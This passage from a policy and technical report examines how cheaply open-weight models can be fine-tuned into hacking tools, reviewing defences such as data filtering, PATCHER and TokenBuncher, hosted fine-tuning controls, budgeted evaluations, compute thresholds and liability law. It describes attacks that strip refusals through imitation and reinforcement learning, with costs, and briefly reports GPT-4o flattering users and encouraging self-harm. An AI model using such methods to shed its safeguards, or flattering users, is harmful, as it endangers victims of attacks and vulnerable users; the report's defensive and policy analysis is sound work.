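The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no attacker has fine-tuned a model this way. Model providers can't see training done on private hardware, and victims see only the incoming commands, which look much the same whichever model wrote them. A dedicated search of criminal forums and seized equipment might find a case.

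Attackers have had little need to train models so far, because cheap general models and free scaffolds were enough for the attacks the NCSC described. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considers it almost certain that most groups outside the top tier will focus on using or repurposing existing commercial and open-source models. It also says that releasing capable open-source models probably makes narrow AI tools easier to build, for both attack and defence.

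## Can open weights be made hard to retrain for harm?

Developers can make some harmful retraining slower and more expensive, but the protection shown so far is modest. The best results come from leaving dangerous biology out of a model's original training data, but the researchers who did this tested it against attacks costing only about $100 in computing. Most other defences protect a model's refusals. Hacking skill is harder to keep out of a model because it overlaps with ordinary programming and an attacker with a verifier needs little expert material to teach it.

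Developers have to build any protection into a model before they release its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users can also switch off any filter that runs alongside an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the effort required.

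### Leaving material out of the original training

Erasing a capability from a finished model rarely lasts. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore it at negligible cost. The alternative is to filter the original training data so that the model never learns the material.

To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models knew much less about the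 target topics and scored no worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. That is four times the Princeton study's budget, but about two-thirds of what the TU Wien team used to train its privilege-escalation model.

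The researchers call this "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They see the training text as the bigger obstacle. Their attack used an existing research dataset of harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, part of a project that cost over $200,000. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data, and even $20,000 would be more than 200 times the computing bill.

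Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the training compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned, not how hard it would be to teach them medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford also tested fine-tuning, and found filtering about ten times as robust to it as a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

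Filtering works only if developers can identify the documents that contain dangerous knowledge and attackers can't easily supply that knowledge later. The second condition fails if the model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger for facts than for hacking, where much of an agent's value comes from acting quickly on what it reads.

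Results from real releases are also mixed. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about what they remove for anyone to explain why results differ.

### Training a model to resist change

Other defences prepare a model for the attack itself. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 of them by aim. Some aim to make harmful training ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing. Others are meant to let the training succeed but damage the model's general ability in the process, so that the attacker gets a compliant model that is no longer useful. Both approaches rely on the real attack resembling the one the developer prepared for. Zloczower and colleagues found that many such defences fail under simple further training, as did Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *TamperBench*.

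One response is to rehearse against a stronger attacker. Earlier methods simulated short attacks, because simulating a long one at every step of the defence costs too much. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack, records how far it moved the model's weights, and reuses that record for many steps. If θ is the current weights and δ the recorded change, the defence minimises

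α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L measures how unlikely the model is to give safe answers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before one.

PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PATCHER complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. With another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%. The test measured only whether the model would comply, so it doesn't show whether PATCHER hinders fine-tuning that adds dangerous skills.

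### Depriving reinforcement learning of variety

Most of these defences are designed for attackers who train the model by imitation. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed one against reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning removed refusals more thoroughly than imitation did and damaged the model's other abilities less.

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, because eight identical refusals earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. TokenBuncher deliberately creates this cold-start problem by training the model to respond to harmful requests in almost the same way every time.

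Feng and colleagues measure variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1, while a split of 99.9% to 0.1% has an entropy of about 0.011. They prove that the gradient, which determines the size of each training update, cannot exceed a constant times √H. In this example, the entropy falls by a factor of 88 but the limit falls only by a factor of about nine. The responses therefore have to become almost identical before the proof guarantees much protection.

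Simply minimising entropy on a set of harmful requests did not protect well against new ones. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too, rewarding low entropy, so that training also covered the model's own unusual responses. They also added random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. An attacker who pushes the model away from its refusals amplifies this noise, which turns the output into nonsense.

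They tested the defence mainly on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against four reinforcement learning algorithms. After the attack, the undefended models gave harmful answers to between 43% and 57% of 400 requests, while the defended models did so for at most 1.25%. On one model, they extended the attack from 100 steps to 500, and the rate was still 1.25%. The rate rose to 13.5% when the harmful requests were very unlike those used to build the defence. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is not a complete solution and that attackers can still make a defended model more harmful through imitation, though this also weakens its abilities.

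They report that the defence also prevents gains in harmful capability, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their test uses four-option questions reworded to show malicious intent. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it refused to answer many of the questions. After the attack, it scored 65% without the defence and 8% with it. These scores depend on both the model's willingness to answer and its knowledge, so they don't show how much it learned.

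### How the tested attacks compare with small budgets

The table compares these tests with the training budgets in earlier sections. The costs are approximate because they use the October H100 rate of $2.74 for every type of processor. The estimate for TokenBuncher's longest test assumes that all 500 steps ran at the same pace as the first 100.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
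| Attacks in five earlier studies listed by Feng and colleagues | 0.4–1.1 | $1–3 |
| TokenBuncher, standard attack | 1.3–1.8 | $4–5 |
| TokenBuncher, longest attack | 8 | $23 |
| Princeton study's whole budget | 8 | $22 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, longest attack | 34 | $93 |
| TU Wien's privilege-escalation model | 53 | $145 |

TokenBuncher has thus resisted retraining on roughly the Princeton budget, and filtering has resisted retraining on several times as much. Neither result is much evidence of whether the defence would stop a criminal group willing to spend $1,000. Claims of longer resistance also need outside confirmation. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers have found that the best last several hundred.

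All these tests used small models. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the same number of steps would be a bigger obstacle to an attacker retraining a model the size of Kimi K3. But a group that can afford to load such a model can probably afford more than a few hundred steps.

### Why hacking skill is hard to block

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Hacking skill doesn't fit either category well. It includes some specialised knowledge, but much of it is reading code, using a command line and working out why a program fails. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to understand its cause. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for data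 filtering.

A filter broad enough to remove hacking skill would probably also remove descriptions of known flaws, the patches that fixed them and much of the material used to teach secure programming. The model would then be worse at the kind of repair work CyberForge trained models to do. A narrower filter would leave more hacking skill for an attacker to build on.

The verifier also weakens the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues consider most important, the need to find or write the missing text. An attacker still has to do this in biology, but in hacking the model can attempt public challenges and be trained on the attempts that pass. Freely available models can also supply successful examples, as they did for Zhuo and colleagues.

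Filtering could still help if it made early successes so rare that a run of a few GPU-hours achieved nothing. An attacker could respond by starting with easier tasks or training on a stronger model's solutions, so filtering would probably only delay them. These studies tested filtering on biology and medicine, so it is unknown whether it would also delay retraining for hacking.

Defences that protect refusals may have no refusal to protect when the task is a CTF challenge, because this is a legitimate exercise that most developers want their models to attempt. TokenBuncher keeps a model's responses to harmless requests varied, so a defended model could probably still learn from a flag check. Extending the defence to all security tasks would prevent this, but it would also stop security companies from training their own tools. Feng and colleagues showed that a defended model could still learn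 number puzzles and school mathematics, but they did not test programming or security work, where the conflict between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate training would be sharpest.

A defence also has to be widely adopted to be useful. An attacker can choose among open-weight models, so protecting one achieves little if an unprotected model of similar ability is available.

### What hosted fine-tuning services can do

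Some companies use their own servers to fine-tune models for customers. Feng and colleagues name OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon as providers that offer reinforcement learning this way. The customer supplies the tasks and a way to score attempts, and the provider runs the training. A provider that keeps the weights can intervene at every stage, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

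A provider that controls a model's weights can start by checking who the customer is. Casper and colleagues list identity checks, misuse monitoring and enforcement of usage policies among the measures that central control makes possible. Identity matters a great deal in security because a penetration-testing company and a criminal group may submit the same training tasks.

The provider can also inspect the training data, but Hossain and colleagues warn that attackers can design harmful data to pass automated moderation. With reinforcement learning, the provider can also inspect the reward code, which defines what counts as success. A reviewer would have good reason to question code that rewards a program for evading a particular antivirus product, as in Avery's project. The check for a CTF flag is less revealing because it may only compare two strings, so a reviewer would also have to examine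 the practice systems to see what the model was learning to attack.

During fine-tuning, the provider can add safety examples or restrict how the model changes, and afterwards it can test the model and repair lost safeguards. Hossain and colleagues note that these measures require control over the fine-tuning, so they are of little use for weights that anyone can download. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also filter sensitive knowledge out of the model and let only trusted customers connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

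None of these controls work if the customer can download the trained weights. An attacker whom a service turns down can rent processors and train an open-weight model instead. Safeguards at hosted services therefore matter most for models that are clearly better than any open-weight model.

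## How should evaluators and lawmakers count small training budgets?

Evaluators should test the modified versions of a model that attackers could afford to make, and report how much money and compute they spent. Lawmakers have mostly counted training operations, which doesn't work for small fine-tunes. The Princeton study used eight GPU-hours, or about 10^19 operations. A 2024 California bill set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25, more than two million times as high. Responsibility for small fine-tunes therefore falls on the original developer, on the person who misuses the result, or on nobody.

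### Testing at a stated budget

Wei and colleagues propose that evaluators set a compute budget and measure how much an attacker could improve an agent within it. The evaluator would vary the prompts, the number and length of attempts, the scaffold and the weights. They compared this approach with seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents, including tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the seven allowed repeated attempts, between 3 and 30 per task. Only one, a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government institutes, varied both the number of attempts and their length. None let the agent rewrite its prompts, revise its workflow or train on its own successes.

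An evaluator following the proposal would try several ways of dividing the budget on practice tasks, then run the best one on separate test tasks. If the evaluator instead tried 20 versions on the test tasks and reported the highest score, some of that score would be due to luck.

Ideally, the evaluator would continue until scores stop rising. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower bound on what a richer attacker could achieve. If it levels off early, more spending on the same methods would probably add little, although an untried method might still help. Testing at several budgets, such as $30, $1,000 and $30,000, would be more useful than testing at one because it would show whether scores are still rising.

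Evaluators should also report both the budget needed to find a training method and the budget needed to repeat it. The two budgets differed more than tenfold for the TU Wien team.

Outside help is harder to account for. Wei and colleagues excluded it to isolate the model's own contribution, but most of the large gains from small hacking budgets involved a teacher. Evaluators could run the test twice, once with the model learning only from its own attempts, which would be more useful in court, and once with any freely available help, which would be more useful for estimating danger.

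### Safety margins and current practice

A developer can't repeat such a test every time somebody invents a better scaffold. The usual solution is a safety margin, taking precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) gave this idea an early numerical basis. It reviewed inexpensive improvements such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than five times the original compute, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

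Suppose a developer expects a model trained with 10^26 operations to be dangerous. If improvements that take little compute can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could become equally dangerous, so precautions should start there. If they can add as much as a 20-fold increase, precautions should start at 5 × 10^24 operations.

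The right margin changes over time and differs between tasks. Davidson and colleagues studied models trained with much less reinforcement learning than current ones, and developers now build in many of the improvements they reviewed. A fivefold margin could be too large for a model like gpt-oss on familiar hacking exercises and too small for a stronger model on harder ones. Testing at a stated budget would let developers measure the margin for each model and task instead of using an old figure.

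Among official documents, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes close to the Princeton proposal. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to match, in their tests, the methods realistic misusers could apply, and the code names fine-tuning as one of them. They also agree to allow a safety margin for capabilities the tests may have missed. The code doesn't set a budget for the simulated attacker, so two developers could both comply while putting in very different amounts of effort.

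Recent tests have fallen short of the Princeton proposal. Thinking Machines, Meta and the British and American institutes tested open-weight models but didn't report training them to be more skilled, so their results don't cover an attacker who pays for such training.

A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If two companies' auditors assume different attacker budgets, their conclusions won't be comparable.

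### Marginal and absolute risk

Evaluators also need a standard for judging a test score. They can judge whether the model can do something dangerous (an absolute standard) or only how much dangerous capability it adds (a marginal standard). Wallace and colleagues applied both to gpt-oss and concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

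The marginal standard is justified because, if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users. Its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose a government considers open-weight models dangerous once they complete a certain simulated attack in 50% of attempts, and the best available model completes it in 30%. Seven developers then release models in turn, each 3 percentage points better than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the seventh model reaches 51%. If $100 of fine-tuning adds 10 points to each model, attackers pass 50% sooner, with the fourth model, which reaches only 42% without fine-tuning.

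A purely absolute standard would stop the seventh release, but attackers could already download a model that scores 48%, so blocking the seventh would prevent only the last 3 points of the increase. Regulators could instead compare every release with the score on a fixed date. With a limit of 10 points above the original 30%, the fourth release would fail, and its developer would have to justify the whole 12-point increase. This seems the best way to stop small increases from adding up, but it works only if the rule covers every developer whose models attackers can obtain.

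OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 shows how safety requirements could drift without anyone intending it. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing the requirements, and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions help, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

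### The arithmetic of compute thresholds

Laws need a way to decide which models they cover, and compute is easier to measure than danger. An H100 running at realistic efficiency performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Eight of them running for an hour therefore perform

8 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

operations. Legal thresholds are far higher, as the table shows. The costs use the October 2026 rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

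| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton study's budget | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8 | $22 |
| TU Wien's privilege-escalation model | 7.6 × 10^19 | 53 | $145 |
| Lowest EU threshold for modifiers when the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 | $63,000 |
| EU threshold for modifying gpt-oss | 1.0 × 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.9 million |
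| EU threshold for modifying a model trained with 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Fine-tuning threshold in California's SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $57 million |
| Threshold for a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million |

The EU thresholds come from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Someone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, and one third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower threshold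 is about 2,900 times the Princeton budget.

The one-third rule also becomes more permissive as models grow. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget for gpt-oss, who could reach the EU threshold for that model by spending about $1.9 million. If training the original model had taken 10^26 operations, reaching the threshold would cost about $63 million, although a small change to the larger model would probably be more dangerous.

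SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for a new covered model. Smaller fine-tunes would have counted as derivatives of the original model, and its developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But gpt-oss took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so neither it nor any cheap hacking model made from it would have been covered.

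Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. A limit low enough to cover the Princeton budget would also cover the first reinforcement learning stage of the Cantonese reasoning model, which took 11 GPU-hours and had nothing to do with hacking. It would still miss attackers who improve only the scaffold, since they use no training compute.

Stability AI, which develops open models, objected to an early draft of the EU's AI Act because it treated powerful new base models and fine-tuned improvements identically. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, the company argued that only well-resourced developers could handle the obligations. Stability AI had an interest in the outcome, but its argument is strong for very small runs, because hobbyists and universities would have to do paperwork that criminals would ignore.

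AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes a set of American proposals from June that would instead regulate how people use AI and leave its development largely to the companies. They would add little to existing law on hacking, because breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime however the attacker got the tool. They also would not stop a developer from releasing a model that is easy to turn into a hacking tool.

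### Modified models in the American bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest published rules on modified models. Six representatives from both parties introduced it on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

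Under this definition, if a model has already taken more than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning it for eight GPU-hours produces another model above the threshold. It isn't clear whether the person who ran those eight hours has "trained" a frontier model in the bill's sense. This would rarely matter in practice, because no small fine-tuner would come near the size at which developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Those duties apply only to large frontier developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also have a licensed outside organisation assess how they handle catastrophic risk.

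Under the bill, releasing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it for the first time, counts as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the large developer would then have to make a disclosure. The definitions don't mention an attacker's budget, but the regulator would have 180 days to write detailed rules, including minimum requirements for the outside assessments. Those rules could require assessors to fine-tune the model with a stated budget before its developer releases the weights.

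Two other features would limit the bill's coverage of hacking models trained on small budgets. It defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. A fine-tuned model that helped criminals carry out thousands of smaller break-ins could cause more total damage without meeting this definition. The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, more models with the same abilities will fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

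The bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same information, which would prevent some of the drift described above. But the bill also refers to weapons help that "is not publicly available". A lawyer could argue that help from a free model is publicly available, so the protection is uncertain.

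Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is early enough to demand fine-tuning tests. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss how the bill defines a new model, which determines whether a modified copy would need its own approval.

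Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but did not mention modified models. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

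The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems aimed at a model that attacks someone without being told to. If a criminal trains a model to break into computers and it does, the criminal intended that action, so the rule might not apply. The final text could settle this by stating whose intentions count.

State laws don't fill the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's definition of deploying a model, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes making the model available for others to modify. Releasing open weights therefore counts as deployment, but the law doesn't make each later modifier a regulated developer. This fits a pattern across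 the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

### Liability for foreseeable modification

Courts could still hold the original developer responsible after harm occurs. Wei and colleagues note that American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, may require courts to consider modifications that a developer could have foreseen. Developers can easily foresee cheap fine-tuning because researchers have published its costs and people have repeatedly released versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed.

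The best argument for holding the original developer liable is that it is the only identifiable party who can act before the weights become public. The attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A developer that expects to pay for foreseeable misuse has a reason to test a model as an attacker would, and to withhold it if the results are bad.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that goes further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, so victims wouldn't have to prove that a model was defective. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to their contributions. In a separate draft on product liability, the institute would judge a model's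 capabilities by both its original design and what it can do after fine-tuning.

Strict liability would still leave victims with the problem of proving that the model made a difference. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p₁ using the model and would have succeeded with probability p₀ using the best alternative. If every attack that works with the alternative also works with the model, the chance that the model made the difference in a successful attack is

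(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model raises an attacker's success rate from 60% (p₀) to 65% (p₁), the probability that it caused a given successful attack is about 8%. American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. On this simple calculation, the developer would have to pay only if the model more than doubled the attacker's success rate.

The choice of alternative can therefore decide the case. TU Wien's training raised a small model's success rate from 41% to 93%, which gives a 56% chance that the training made the difference in a successful run. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, succeeded in 99% of runs on the same tasks, and compared with that model, the fine-tuned one added nothing. Liability based on marginal harm would have the same weakness as marginal-risk testing, because each developer could point to the others' models.

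Opponents also argue that a developer shouldn't be liable for a crime it neither intended nor assisted, particularly when the same model helps many more people repair software. Current technical defences offer only modest protection against retraining, so a developer facing strict liability might have no effective precaution except keeping the weights private. Open models would then come mainly from companies that are rich enough to insure themselves or that the courts can't reach.

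Liability for negligence would be a reasonable compromise. A developer would have to pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, and a regulator could define part of that care as testing the model at a stated attacker budget and acting on the results. If someone later caused harm with $100 of fine-tuning, a developer that had found little added danger at $1 million would have a good defence, but one that had never run the test would not. This approach would leave some victims without compensation, but it would reward developers for testing and acting on the results, the precaution they most often skip.

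Congress has discussed similar ideas. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Any American liability rule would be hard to enforce against the developers whose models attackers are likely to choose. The Princeton and TU Wien teams both started with models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kimi K3 is also Chinese. An American victim could sue the developer of such a model, but might struggle to collect damages if the company had few assets in the United States.
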